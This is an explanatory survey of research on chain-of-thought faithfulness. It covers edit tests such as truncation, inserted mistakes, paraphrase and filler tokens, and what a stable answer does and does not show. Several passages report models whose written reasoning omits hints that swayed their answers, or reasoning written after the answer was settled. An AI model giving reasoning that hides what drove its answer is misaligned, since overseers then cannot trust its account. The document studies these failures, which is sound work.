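# When Editing a Language Model's Chain of Thought Leaves Its Answer Unchanged

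## Chains of thought, prior answers and edit tests

A chain of thought is the reasoning text that a language model writes before its final answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put a few worked examples into the prompt and found that large models then wrote out their own steps and solved many more word problems. Developers have since trained reasoning models, usually by reinforcement learning, to write long chains before answering. Because the chain is in ordinary language and comes before the answer, people naturally read it as an account of how the model got there. In an edit test, a researcher checks that reading by cutting the chain short, altering it or swapping in a contradictory one, and seeing whether the final answer changes.

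Editing a model's chain of thought often leaves its answer unchanged. Sometimes this is because the chain had no effect on the answer. The model may also have corrected the damage made by the edit, or the edit may have missed the part of the chain the answer depended on. These cases look alike from the outside, and telling them apart requires care about how a chain can affect an answer.

### How the chain becomes input

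A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes how the network takes in the text so far and gives a probability to every token that might come next. Each run of the network is called a forward pass. To produce text, the software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end, and runs the network again on the longer text, so each token the model writes becomes part of the input to every later pass.

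In an illustration from Wei and colleagues, a model is asked how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 to make lunch and buys 6 more. When the model had to answer at once, it gave 27. With worked examples in the prompt, it wrote that 23 - 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, then answered 9. The 9 was already in the text before the model gave its final answer.

In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) separated the reasoning from the answer by prompting the model twice. The first prompt was the question plus "Let's think step by step", and the model wrote a chain. The second prompt was the question, the chain and a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", and the model filled in the number. On GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, accuracy rose from 10.4% to 40.7%. The chain must come before the answer to affect it,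 because a token can influence only later tokens. When Wei and colleagues put the reasoning after the answer, accuracy on GSM8K was about the same as with no reasoning.

Here q is the question, c is the chain and a is an answer. The prior, P(a | q), is the distribution of probabilities the model gives to the possible answers when it sees the question without any written reasoning. P(a | q, c) is the distribution once the chain is in the text. Researchers can read both distributions directly on multiple-choice questions. In the first large edit study, *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked for the single most likely answer after the chain and recorded the next-token probability of each option's letter. In the cafeteria illustration, the prior favours 27 and the distribution after the chain favours 9.

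A model that samples its text could write many different chains of thought for the same question q. The probability that it ends on answer a after reasoning is therefore an average over those chains: the sum, over all chains c, of P(c | q) × P(a | q, c). An edit test holds q fixed, replaces c with an altered chain c′, and compares P(a | q, c) with P(a | q, c′).

### Two routes from question to answer

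The question is still in the text once the chain of thought has been written, so the forward pass that produces the answer can draw on it. The question therefore has two causal routes to the answer, one direct and one through the chain.

*Making Reasoning Matter* (2024) treats the chain as a mediator in this sense and uses causal mediation analysis, a statistical method, to measure the two routes separately. It pairs a question with the chain from a different question. Suppose the question now has 24 apples while the chain still has 23 - 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9. If the model answers 10, the change came by the direct route, because the chain stayed the same. If the question instead has the original 23 apples, the chain has 24 - 20 = 4 and 4 + 6 = 10, and the model answers 10, the change came through the chain.

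Both routes can be available at once, and for an easy problem both lead to 9. If an edit blocks the route through the chain and the answer stays the same, the direct route was sufficient, but this shows very little about whether the model was using the chain before the edit. The direct route also does not require the model to have had its answer before it began to write. The network can process the question again at every forward pass, including the last one, so it may work out the 9 only when it has to give an answer.

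### Why a stable answer can hide dependence

Suppose there are two possible answers, one right and one wrong, and the model gives the right one probability p. The log-odds of the right answer are ln(p / (1 - p)), which is zero when p is 0.5, positive when p is higher and negative when p is lower. Suppose also that a contradictory chain lowers the log-odds by 2.

If the prior is 0.95, the log-odds fall from 2.94 to 0.94, a probability of about 0.72, and the model still answers correctly. If the prior is 0.60, the log-odds fall from 0.41 to -1.59, a probability of about 0.17, and the answer flips. The chain lowered the log-odds by 2 both times, but an experimenter who recorded only the final answers would report that it influenced the model only on the second question.

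A push of this size changes the answer only if the model's prior probability for it was below about 0.88. The share of answers that flip in an edit test therefore depends heavily on how many of the questions have priors above that threshold, and so on how easy the questions are for that model. Recording probabilities is a partial remedy, since it makes a fall from 0.95 to 0.72 visible even though the answer stays the same.

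This example illustrates the problem and is not a claim about the model's internal arithmetic. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, studied what happens when a tool or a user proposes an answer to a model. They point out that one can always write the final log-odds as the prior log-odds plus a shift, because that defines the shift. Whether the prior keeps its full weight has to be measured, and on their arithmetic problems it did not. Its weight was between 0.20 and 0.65 in all nine models, while simple addition requires a weight of 1. At 0.65, the 0.95 prior contributes 1.91 instead of 2.94, and the same push of -2 would narrowly overturn it. Their proposals came from outside the model, so the weights may well differ for a model's own chain.

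Edit tests show that a model can keep most of its answers when its chain of thought is removed, yet change many of them when the chain is replaced with a wrong one. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, gave five small models four kinds of two-option question. When they replaced the chain with an ellipsis, at most 20% of answers flipped in 18 of the 20 pairings of model and task. Flips were more common when they substituted a chain that argued for the opposite answer. On a task about spotting anachronisms, where chains helped accuracy least, this substitution changed more than half of every model's answers. A wrong chain gives the model an argument against its original answer, whereas an ellipsis only removes support for it.

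### Forced answers and resumed reasoning

After editing a chain of thought, an experimenter can use one of two protocols to get an answer from the model. The protocols measure different things, but people often present results from one as if they came from the other.

A forced answer is one that the model must give immediately, without further reasoning. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) describes a typical procedure for reasoning models. The experimenter cuts the chain after step i, inserts the marker that ends the model's thinking, adds the opening words of an answer, and lets the model complete it. Repeating this after every step gives a series of answers A0, A1, ..., An, where A0 is the answer with no reasoning. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) uses much the same procedure with multiple-choice questions.

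Under the other protocol, called resumed reasoning, the model continues writing after the edit and then answers. Lanham and colleagues used both protocols. They forced the model to answer from shortened chains, and in a separate test they put a mistake into one sentence and had the model write the rest of the chain from there.

Suppose the cafeteria chain is changed to begin 23 - 20 = 5. A forced answer right after this edit could be 11 if the model builds on the false step, or 9 if it works from the question. With resumed reasoning, the model might write 5 + 6 = 11, or it might write that 23 - 20 is actually 3 and continue to 9. In the notation above, the forced answer gives P(a | q, c′), and resumed reasoning averages the answer probabilities over everything the model might write after c′.

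*Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) tested 90 points in the chains of thought of a 1.5-billion-parameter model where a forced answer was correct. At each point, it inserted a remark that an earlier step was mistaken and that the answer should be some wrong value W. Answers forced right after the remark equalled W in 64.4% of cases and were correct in only 32.2%. Most of these cases would count as successful corruptions in a forced-answer study, but the paper concludes that the right decision at such points is to keep reasoning.

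*VERS* (2026) compared the protocols without planting any error. On 387 questions, the model reasoned until four consecutive forced answers, taken at paragraph breaks, agreed. Ending the reasoning there and having the model write its answer lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points compared with letting it continue, and by 7.1 points on questions where the settled answer was wrong. So the model can still change its answer if it keeps reasoning after repeated forced answers agree. The method of forcing also mattered. Returning the settled answer directly gave 39.5% accuracy, while closing the reasoning and letting the model write an answer from the same text gave 49.4%. The forcing phrase mattered less in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*. When a shortened chain produced an answer both with and without the phrase, both answers were correct or both were wrong in 85.7% of cases.

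### Five explanations of a stable answer

Suppose, then, that someone edits the cafeteria chain and the model still answers 9. There are five explanations to consider.

1. The answer was settled in advance. The prior already puts nearly all its weight on 9, and the model would have given that answer whatever the chain contained.
2. The model recovered from the error. It read 23 - 20 = 5 and got back to 9 anyway, either by writing a correction or by silently reworking the sum from the question.
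3. The chain was redundant. Delete "23 - 20 = 3" and the 3 is still there in "3 + 6 = 9". The leave-one-out effect, which is the change in the answer's probability when one part goes and the rest stays, can then be close to zero for a part whose content the model needs. (Shapley values, which average a part's contribution over all the orders in which the parts could be added, are an attempt to share out the credit more fairly.)
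4. The model copied a stated answer. If the chain closes with "The answer is 9" and the edit touches only the steps above, the model can repeat the last line.
5. The edit was too weak or too odd to count. Perhaps it changed the wording and left the numbers alone, or perhaps it inserted a sentence so unlike the model's own writing that the model passed over it.

There is evidence that the last three are plausible. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, gave models chains with correct steps and a wrong final line. Models with around 7 billion parameters followed that line, and their accuracy fell to zero or close to it. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, found that reasoning models often write a deleted idea again later in the chain, so the redundancy appears only after the edit. They also found that inserting sentences the model itself could plausibly have written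 at a given point affected its decisions much more than inserting sentences written by hand or taken from elsewhere, which had small and unstable effects.

The explanations can overlap. Silent recovery is especially hard to tell apart from the first, because both use the direct route and differ only in when the model worked out the answer, which the final answer doesn't show. Not all five are evidence against the chain, since only the first implies that the model wasn't using the chain when it wrote it. A redundant chain, for example, may carry out all the reasoning twice.

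### Dependence, faithfulness and omission

Researchers usually discuss edit tests in debates about faithfulness, which is how accurately the written reasoning represents the process that produced the answer. Post-hoc reasoning is written after the answer is already settled, so it does not determine the answer. A chain of thought always comes before the answer on the page, but Lanham and colleagues note that this order does not mean the chain caused the answer.

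They also note that a chain can be post-hoc and still accurate. A model might compute 9 in a single forward pass by subtracting and then adding, and afterwards write out exactly those two steps. A model that disregards its chain is also not always misbehaving. Cox and colleagues consider a model that can answer an easy question immediately but is then given reasoning that contains a mistake. It can give the right answer, which the reasoning does not support, or the wrong answer that the reasoning implies. Most users would prefer the right answer, even though the chain would then be a false account of how the model reached it.

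A different failure, easily confused with this one, occurs when the chain leaves out something that caused the answer, even though the answer may depend on the chain. In 2025 Anthropic added hints about the answer to test questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one option. In cases where the models used the hints, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its chain 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%.

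The chains in the remaining cases may still have influenced the answers. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) took chains that a model had written under a hint without mentioning it, and placed them after the same question with the hint removed. With the professor hint, the chains alone raised the probability of the hinted answer for all three of their main models on all three tasks. In Qwen-3-32B, a larger reasoning model, chains written under a different hint lowered it. Zaman and Srivastava call chains that omit the hint incomplete, and argue that incompleteness is different from unfaithfulness. Macar and colleagues transplanted chains of this kind one sentence at a time on 40 questions, and the share of hinted answers usually rose gradually, with no single sentence responsible. The hint had biased many small choices in the chains, including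 how often the model stopped to reconsider. The word "Wait" appeared 30% less often in the hinted chains.

An edit test could well show that the answer depends strongly on such a chain, even though the chain omits the hint. The cafeteria chain could have the opposite problem if the model would have answered 9 without it, even though every step is correct and nothing is left out.

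## Cutting, corrupting or blanking the whole chain

Researchers altered written reasoning in prompts before they began to edit a model's own chains. In 2022 two groups tested prompts whose worked examples contained wrong reasoning. In *Text and Patterns*, Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh (2022) gave PaLM-62B, a Google model, examples with false equations such as 5 + 3 = 7. Its accuracy on GSM8K fell only from 27.4% to 24.4%, compared with 10.1% when the examples had no reasoning. False date arithmetic lowered accuracy on questions about dates by less than half a point. But on a task about whether sentences about athletes are plausible, false reasoning lowered accuracy from 93.7% to 46.0%, below the 71.1% the model scored without reasoning.

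Wang, Min and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, rewrote every example in the prompt so that the steps no longer led to the answer. In one, Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, and the question is how many remain after they eat 35. A sound solution starts by adding 32 and 42, but the rewritten one works out that the sister has 10 more than Leah, adds 35, and subtracts an unexplained 6 to reach the correct answer, 39. With examples like this, a 175-billion-parameter version of InstructGPT solved 39.5% of GSM8K problems, against 48.5% with sound examples and 15.4% with no reasoning. Relevance and order mattered more than validity, as accuracy was 23.1% when the steps were out of order and 11.0% when their numbers and wording had nothing to do with the question.

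These results don't show that models ignore their own reasoning, because the errors were in the prompt and the model still wrote a new chain for each question. Wang and colleagues read those chains and found that almost all the ones ending in a correct answer reached it by valid steps. The examples seem to have shown the model what format to use, and it could already do the sums. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) reports the same for GPT-4 on shift ciphers, where every letter moves a fixed number of places along the alphabet.

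*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) put the errors in the training data instead of the prompt. It trained models the size of GPT-2 on problems paired with reasoning from unrelated problems. The models never wrote a valid chain, but they correctly answered 82% of problems that resembled those in training. The paper adds that an invalid chain does not rule out useful reasoning inside the network.

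### Four tests on one large model

Lanham and colleagues edited a model's own chains of thought. Their main model was a dialogue assistant with 175 billion parameters. They gave it eight multiple-choice tasks on which they expected reasoning to help, and sampled 100 chains for each question. The chains averaged four sentences, far shorter than those of today's reasoning models.

Their first test was truncation, which they call early answering. They gave the model none of its chain, then the first sentence, then the first two, and so on, forcing an answer each time. They counted how often these answers matched the one the model gave after the complete chain. If the model had its answer from the start, the answers will match however little of the chain it sees.

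To get one number per task, they plotted the match rate as a curve and measured the area over it. Let m(t) be the share of forced answers that match when the model sees a fraction t of the chain. The area-over-the-curve score is

AOC = 1 − ∫₀¹ m(t) dt,

which is the area between the curve and the 100% line. They calculated it separately for chains of each length and averaged the results, with more weight on the common lengths. Suppose that some four-sentence chains give match rates of 40%, 45%, 50%, 80% and 100% after zero, one, two, three and four sentences. If straight lines join these points, the area under them is about 0.61 and the score is 0.39.

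A score of 0 means that no cut changed an answer. The score rises when more answers depend on the chain and when those answers settle later in it, so the same score can have different causes. A score of 0.10 could come from 20% of answers changing halfway through the chain or from 10% changing at the very end.

| Task | Kind of question | AOC, truncation | AOC, mistakes | Accuracy without chain | Accuracy with chain |
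|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA | Algebra word problems | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA | Logic, from a civil service exam | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU | Exams in 57 subjects | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| HellaSwag | Choosing how a text continues | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59% | 63% |
| OpenBookQA | Elementary science | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82% | 84% |
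| ARC Challenge | Harder school science | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88% | 90% |
| ARC Easy | School science | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The chain changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, but less than 10% of the time on the three science tasks at the bottom of the table. On AQuA, the match rate stayed low until the last two sentences of the chain.

In the second test, a separate model wrote a false sentence to insert into the chain, and the original model resumed reasoning after it. One AQuA question states that 30% of "Huhulians" own a TV and that 24% of those own at least four. The model's original chain multiplied the two figures and got 7.2%, which was option D. In the corrupted version, the 24% became 20%. The model continued from there, got 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%.

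Lanham and colleagues note that in such cases the model often picks the multiple-choice option closest to its result. This can hide the answer's dependence on the chain of thought. Here 7.2% was slightly closer to 6% than 4.67% was. Had the model chosen 7.2%, the test would have counted the unchanged answer as a sign of post-hoc reasoning, although the model had followed the false step exactly.

Every task scored higher for mistakes than for truncation, much as Cox and colleagues found that contradictory chains flip more answers than missing ones. Some of the difference may also be due to chance, because the model regenerated the rest of the chain after the mistake, and two chains sampled for the same question can end in different answers even without an inserted mistake.

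The third test, paraphrase, checked whether the exact wording of a chain might carry information that people cannot read. A model that could not see the question reworded the beginning of each chain, and the original model wrote the rest. Lanham and colleagues did not paraphrase the ending because it nearly always states the answer, and any good paraphrase would state it too. Accuracy stayed almost the same on nearly all the tasks. Here a stable result counts in the chain's favour, because it suggests that the gain in accuracy comes from the meaning of the text and not from a code in its phrasing.

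For the fourth test, they replaced the chain with filler tokens, which were rows of dots. A longer text gives the network more computation before it answers, which might have explained why the chain helped. They tried every length from no dots up to the longest chain sampled for the question, in steps of five tokens. Accuracy did not rise on any task, and it fell slightly on TruthfulQA and OpenBookQA. Later work, however, has found that models can do some computation over filler tokens.

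People now use the name "filler tokens" for a different measurement. Zaman and Srivastava replace the whole chain with a single "..." and count the chain as unfaithful if the answer stays the same. This is close to truncating the chain to nothing. The 2023 version measured accuracy and did not count an unchanged answer as a sign of unfaithfulness.

### Sensitivity and the accuracy gained from reasoning

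Answers don't always depend most on the chain in the tasks where reasoning raises accuracy most. AQuA has both the highest scores and the largest gain in accuracy, 15 points. LogiQA has the second-highest truncation score, although reasoning raised accuracy by only one point. On HellaSwag, reasoning lowered accuracy by almost five points, yet the score is higher than on four tasks where reasoning helped.

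A chain can change many answers while barely raising accuracy. Suppose the chain turns a share r of the answers from wrong to right, a share h from right to wrong, and a share w from one wrong option to another. The gain in accuracy is r − h, while the share of answers that change is r + h + w. If the chain corrects 12 answers in 100, spoils 11 and moves 10 between wrong options, then 33 answers change but accuracy rises by only one point. A model misled by its chain is still using it, and many chains on HellaSwag must have misled the model.

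Accuracy without the chain is a much better guide to the truncation scores. Sorting the eight tasks from lowest to highest by this accuracy gives almost exactly the order of the truncation scores, with only TruthfulQA clearly out of place. On ARC Easy, the model was right 96% of the time without a chain, which left few answers for the chain to correct. Lanham and colleagues likewise suggest that the model relies on its chain for AQuA and LogiQA because it cannot do these tasks well without one. They also consider whether the reason is that the written steps in logical problems imply an answer more clearly.

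Another reason uncertain questions score high is that the chains sampled for one question end in different answers, and a single answer forced from an empty chain can't match them all. If 60 of 100 chains end in A and 40 in B, the forced answer will disagree with at least 40. A model that guesses on a hard question will therefore look sensitive to its chain. In a sense it is, since the answer depended on which chain it happened to write, but that is different from using the chain to work out the problem.

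### Model size and difficulty

Answers to science questions might be stable because of the subject, or because the questions are easy for a 175-billion-parameter model. To separate these explanations, Lanham and colleagues ran the same tasks on smaller models. They measured the share of answers that differ with and without the chain, which takes less compute than the full tests and had ranked the tasks in much the same way.

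On seven of the eight tasks, the 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter model. On six tasks, it changed its answer more often than models of any other size, including smaller ones. Models below 13B gained little or no accuracy from reasoning, and Lanham and colleagues suspect these models were not yet capable of using it.

They then tested addition, where they could control the difficulty. Each problem had 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers of two or three digits, and the model had to produce the sum instead of choosing an option. On every version, larger models were more likely to give the same answer with and without reasoning. Models of any given size also did this more often on easier sums. Every problem was addition, so subject matter can't explain these differences, which makes the ability to answer without reasoning the more likely cause on the other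 tasks as well.

Lanham and colleagues describe this as larger models producing less faithful reasoning, but their measurement shows only how often the model needs the chain to reach its answer. A large model that could add eight numbers directly might still take the total from its written working. They acknowledge the general problem that they had no independent view of the model's real reasoning, so they could not know how much weight to give each test.

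### Splitting the question into subquestions

In the companion study *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) tried to make answers depend more on the written reasoning by changing its form. They tested a model built on the same base as Claude 1.3 on 1,200 multiple-choice questions from four tasks. One question was whether the band The Shins formed before the band Paramore. A decomposition splits this into two subquestions, when The Shins formed (1996) and when Paramore formed (2004).

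They tried two versions of question decomposition. In chain-of-thought decomposition, the model writes all the subquestions and answers in one continuous text. In factored decomposition, it answers each subquestion in a separate context without the original question, then receives the original question along with the collected answers. They ran the truncation and mistake tests on both versions and on ordinary chains of thought.

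| Form of reasoning | Accuracy | Truncation sensitivity | Answers changed by a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chain of thought | 86.0% | 10.8 | 9.6% |
| Chain-of-thought decomposition | 85.6% | 11.7 | 28.7% |
| Factored decomposition | 81.8% | 20.5 | 33.6% |

Truncation sensitivity is again the area over the curve, on a scale of 0 to 100. The 9.6% for ordinary chains is low, given that Radhakrishnan and colleagues found errors that should almost certainly have changed the answer in over two-thirds of the corrupted samples they examined.

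The middle row is the most informative. It uses the same model and questions as the row above, and accuracy is almost identical, so the model could presumably answer equally well before it wrote any reasoning. Truncation sensitivity barely changed, as expected if it mainly reflects that ability, but mistakes changed three times as many answers. The ability to answer without reasoning therefore can't fully explain stable answers, and the form of the text must matter too. Perhaps a bare statement that The Shins formed in 2006 is harder for the model to bypass than the same error in the middle of a paragraph. Radhakrishnan and colleagues similarly suggest that decomposition spells out how each answer bears on the next question and on the conclusion.

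Factored decomposition raised both measures but lowered accuracy by about four points. Accuracy was still higher than the 79.7% that the model scored from worked examples without any reasoning. Some of the drop came from subquestions that made no sense on their own, so the model could not answer them in a separate context.

When an answer depended more on the written reasoning, the reasoning did not always explain it better. When the user suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by 21.3 points with ordinary chains, 29.1 with chain-of-thought decomposition and 9.2 with factored decomposition. The reasoning never mentioned the suggestion. Chain-of-thought decompositions influenced the answer more than ordinary chains did, but the suggestion they left out also had a larger effect.

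### The same tests on newer models

Since 2025 several groups have repeated these tests, mostly on open models, where experimenters can edit the chain and read the answer probabilities. Of the 2023 results, the link between stable answers and the model's existing knowledge has held up best.

Resck, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Reliance Hypothesis*, adapted all four tests to four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They asked each model the same multiple-choice questions in eight languages, from English to Yoruba. Models have seen far less text in Yoruba and can recall fewer facts in it, so switching languages weakens a model's knowledge without changing the question. For the mistake test, they replaced one word in the chain with its opposite. On questions that mainly required knowledge, this lowered the probability of the model's answer by more than a negligible amount in 4% of cases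 in English and 35% in Yoruba. On questions about world religions, accuracy fell from about 80% in English to 30% in Yoruba, and the share of answers that flipped rose from 2% to about 10%. In mathematics and logic, where the model has to compute the answer in any language, the average effect of a mistake did not depend on how much text the models had seen in that language.

The Yoruba figures rest on a small and possibly unusual sample, because only 35% of the models' Yoruba responses contained both a chain and an answer in the required form, compared with 97% in English. Within each language, answers the model was less sure of were no more sensitive to mistakes than the rest. This may not count against the explanation from prior knowledge, because Resck and colleagues measured confidence after the chain, when the model typically gave its answer a probability close to 100%. The explanation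 concerns the model's confidence before the chain, which could have been very different.

Across all languages and tasks, the one-word mistakes that Resck and colleagues introduced flipped only 8% of answers. This figure isn't comparable with those from 2023, because Lanham and colleagues had the model resume its reasoning after the mistake. Resck and colleagues left the rest of the chain in place and measured the answer straight away, so the model could still use any correct steps after the altered word, and often the conclusion too.

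The 2023 paraphrase result holds as long as the paraphrase preserves the content. Resck and colleagues had a model reword the first three-quarters of each chain and found that 16% of answers flipped, twice as many as when mistakes were added. The model had changed much of the text despite instructions to keep the meaning, so they treated the rewording as a form of corruption. *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026) kept only paraphrases that preserved every name and number in the chain, and these overturned just 1 to 3% of correct answers in Qwen3 models of 4 to 32 billion parameters. In *Investigating Faithfulness in Large Audio Language Models* (2025), two models that answer questions about sound recordings kept nearly all their answers under paraphrase but changed many more when the chain was cut short, corrupted with logical errors or replaced with dummy text.

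The paraphrase test also behaves differently from the others when developers train models on these tests. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) trained models to score better on one test, then measured them on all four. Supervised training on the mistake test raised the scores for mistakes, truncation and filler tokens by 0.05 to 0.09, but lowered the paraphrase score by about 0.06. A model that has learned to rely more on its chain may well be more sensitive to changes of wording too. A second training method, which uses pairs of better and worse responses, had smaller and less consistent effects on the other tests.

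The amount of a chain that an experimenter alters does not reliably predict the effect on the answer. In *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence*, deleting a step overturned 5% to 11% of correct answers. Replacing the correct answer throughout the chain with the title of an irrelevant paragraph overturned 40% to 58%, even though the model could still see all the evidence. In roughly 30 to 40% of cases, the model gave the inserted title as its answer. Garcia found similar copying when a chain with correct steps ended in a wrong final line. The position of the altered text also matters. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026), corrupting 20% of the text before the point where a model's forced answer stopped changing left 61% of its answers on competition mathematics unchanged. The same amount of corruption after that point left 95% unchanged, a difference that a single score for the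 whole chain would average out.

Later results on the finding about model size are more complicated. Newer reasoning models still show the effect on general multiple-choice questions. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) truncated and corrupted the chains of models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, and found that larger models relied less on their chains. *Reasoning Theater* reports a similar trend on MMLU questions for versions of DeepSeek-R1. The larger the model, the more accurately its final answer could be predicted at the very start of the chain, although the 7B, 14B and 32B versions differed little.

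Large reasoning models sometimes keep the same answer after their chain is corrupted because they repair the errors. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes models, especially larger ones, that reached the right answer after corrupted reasoning even when the experimenters had removed the question and left only the damaged chain. These models must have used the chain, but the mistake test would score them as ignoring it.

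The opposite trend appears when a model can't solve a problem without writing out the steps. Xin (2026), in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, gave 25 open models a puzzle with four lettered boxes and a list of swaps. Each model wrote down the arrangement after every swap. Xin replaced one arrangement with a wrong one and let the model continue. Because each arrangement follows from the one before, the wrong one implies a specific final answer. In the Qwen3 family, the smallest models, with 0.6 billion parameters, gave that answer in 16 to 18% of runs, and the 14-billion-parameter models did so in 97 to 100%. No model repaired the error in more than 6% of runs, but Xin had switched off the models' long reasoning mode, and the fixed format left little room for corrections.

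The low figures for small models mostly reflect limited ability, since a model that loses track of the boxes can't follow a false arrangement any better than a true one. Across all 25 models, the tendency to follow the edit correlated at 0.99 with the accuracy of the written steps. Ability doesn't fully explain the low figures, though, because the smallest Qwen3 models followed the edit only about 40% of the time even when Xin counted only the puzzles they had tracked correctly up to the edited step. Xin also describes a 2024 study in which Bentham and colleagues replicated the original tests and found that small models often favour particular answer options whatever the chain contains. After they corrected for this, small models' answers seemed to depend much more on their reasoning. That may explain part of the odd dip below 13B in 2023.

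Size seems to do two things at once, then. A larger model can answer more questions outright, which makes its answers more stable, and it is also better at carrying forward what it has written, which makes them less so. Which of these wins depends on whether the model could have managed without the chain. (Neither tells us whether a model will admit to using a hint. On that measure *Lie to Me* (2026) found almost no relation to size across 12 reasoning models.)

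In Xin's puzzle, even the best models did no better than chance (one in 24) on four or more swaps without written steps. With only two swaps, accuracy without written steps rose from 9% in the smallest post-trained Qwen3 model to 58% in the largest.

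## What models answer without written reasoning

In the 2023 edit tests, a model's accuracy on a task without written reasoning was the best predictor of how often its answers stayed the same without the chain. That comparison was between whole tasks, but researchers can also measure the prior, P(a | q), for each question and test how well it predicts the model's answer after reasoning. The prior may also affect the chain, because if one answer is already more probable than the others, the model may write reasoning that leads to it.

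### Measuring the prior

The usual way to find a model's answer without written reasoning is to ask for it immediately and record the probability of each option. In *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wan, Jia and Li (2025) scored the full text of each option. They averaged the log-probabilities of its tokens, so that long options were not penalized for their length, and rescaled the results to add up to 1. An option that is a common phrase may still score well regardless of the question.

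They then summarised the prior in two numbers. One is the normalised entropy,

H = −(1 / ln n) Σ P(aᵢ | q) ln P(aᵢ | q),

where n is the number of options. It is 0 when one option has all the probability and 1 when every option has the same. The two priors from the earlier example, 0.95 and 0.60 on one of two options, have entropies of 0.29 and 0.97.

Entropy measures how strong a prior is, but not whether it favours the right answer. Wan and colleagues therefore also calculated what they call empirical difficulty, the log-probability of the best-scoring wrong option minus that of the right one. With two options, this is the log-odds of the right answer with the sign reversed, so a prior of 0.95 on the right answer gives a difficulty of −2.94. A large positive value means the model is confidently wrong.

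A cruder measure is how often the answers with and without reasoning agree. It doesn't require access to probabilities, so it works on closed models, but sampling can distort it. If a model's answers split 60 to 40 between two options both before and after reasoning, one answer sampled with reasoning and one sampled without will match only 52% of the time, even though reasoning has not changed the distribution. Comparing the most likely answers avoids this problem, but it treats priors of 0.60 and 0.95 as the same.

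All three measures, like the forced answers in *VERS*, depend on how the experimenter asks for the answer. Reasoning models get little practice at answering immediately during training, so a poor direct answer may reflect the unfamiliar format as well as missing knowledge.

### How a strong prior shapes the chain

Wan and colleagues tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on five multiple-choice datasets. They ran one dataset, StrategyQA, a second time with the facts needed for each question in the prompt. The table gives accuracy without and then with a chain of thought.

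| Task | Mistral-7B | Llama3-8B | OLMo2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 71.1% → 69.0% | 70.5% → 74.2% | 62.3% → 76.6% |
| SocialIQA (social situations) | 65.1% → 65.3% | 56.4% → 63.1% | 54.2% → 64.3% |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 80.4% → 79.6% | 72.1% → 75.7% | 66.6% → 71.3% |
| StrategyQA (yes/no, several facts) | 59.4% → 62.9% | 64.2% → 66.8% | 57.2% → 60.7% |
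| StrategyQA with facts supplied | 73.4% → 80.8% | 76.0% → 81.7% | 71.2% → 73.8% |
| AQuA (algebra) | 21.7% → 34.3% | 29.1% → 48.0% | 24.4% → 52.8% |

AQuA questions have five options, so Mistral's 21.7% is about what guessing would give. A model that is guessing has no useful prior, and reasoning helps it a good deal. Mistral was highly confident about many CommonsenseQA questions before it wrote anything, and reasoning did slightly more harm than good there. Subject matter doesn't fully explain the difference, because OLMo2 gained more from reasoning on CommonsenseQA than Mistral did on AQuA's algebra questions.

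On individual questions, a strong prior did predict a stable result. When the entropy was low, Mistral's right answers on CommonsenseQA tended to stay right and its wrong answers tended to stay wrong. When it was high, answers changed in both directions. Wan and colleagues compare this to confirmation bias, the human tendency to look for and interpret evidence in ways that support an existing belief. The comparison fits best where the model was confidently wrong and reasoning failed to correct it, since keeping a confident answer that is correct is hardly a bias.

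To find out where the prior has its effect, the researchers split the process into two stages: writing the chain, P(c | q), and answering from it, P(a | q, c). They had four stronger language models read each of Mistral's chains and vote on which answer it supported. They could then check separately whether the chain supported the option the prior favoured and whether Mistral's final answer followed the chain.

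The chains from the first stage clearly reflected the prior. When its entropy was low, the chains were shorter and more likely to state a conclusion outright, with more of their text explaining the favoured answer and fewer reasons against the others. They also supported the prior's top option more often. At higher entropy, chains were more likely to rule options out explicitly.

In the second stage, Mistral's final answer mostly matched its chain of thought. As the prior favoured a wrong answer more strongly, accuracy fell steadily, but the rate of matching changed much less. Most of the added errors therefore came from chains that supported the wrong option. The prior also affected this stage. When it was weak, the final answer depended more on the chain's quality and layout, and Mistral more often gave an answer that its own chain didn't support.

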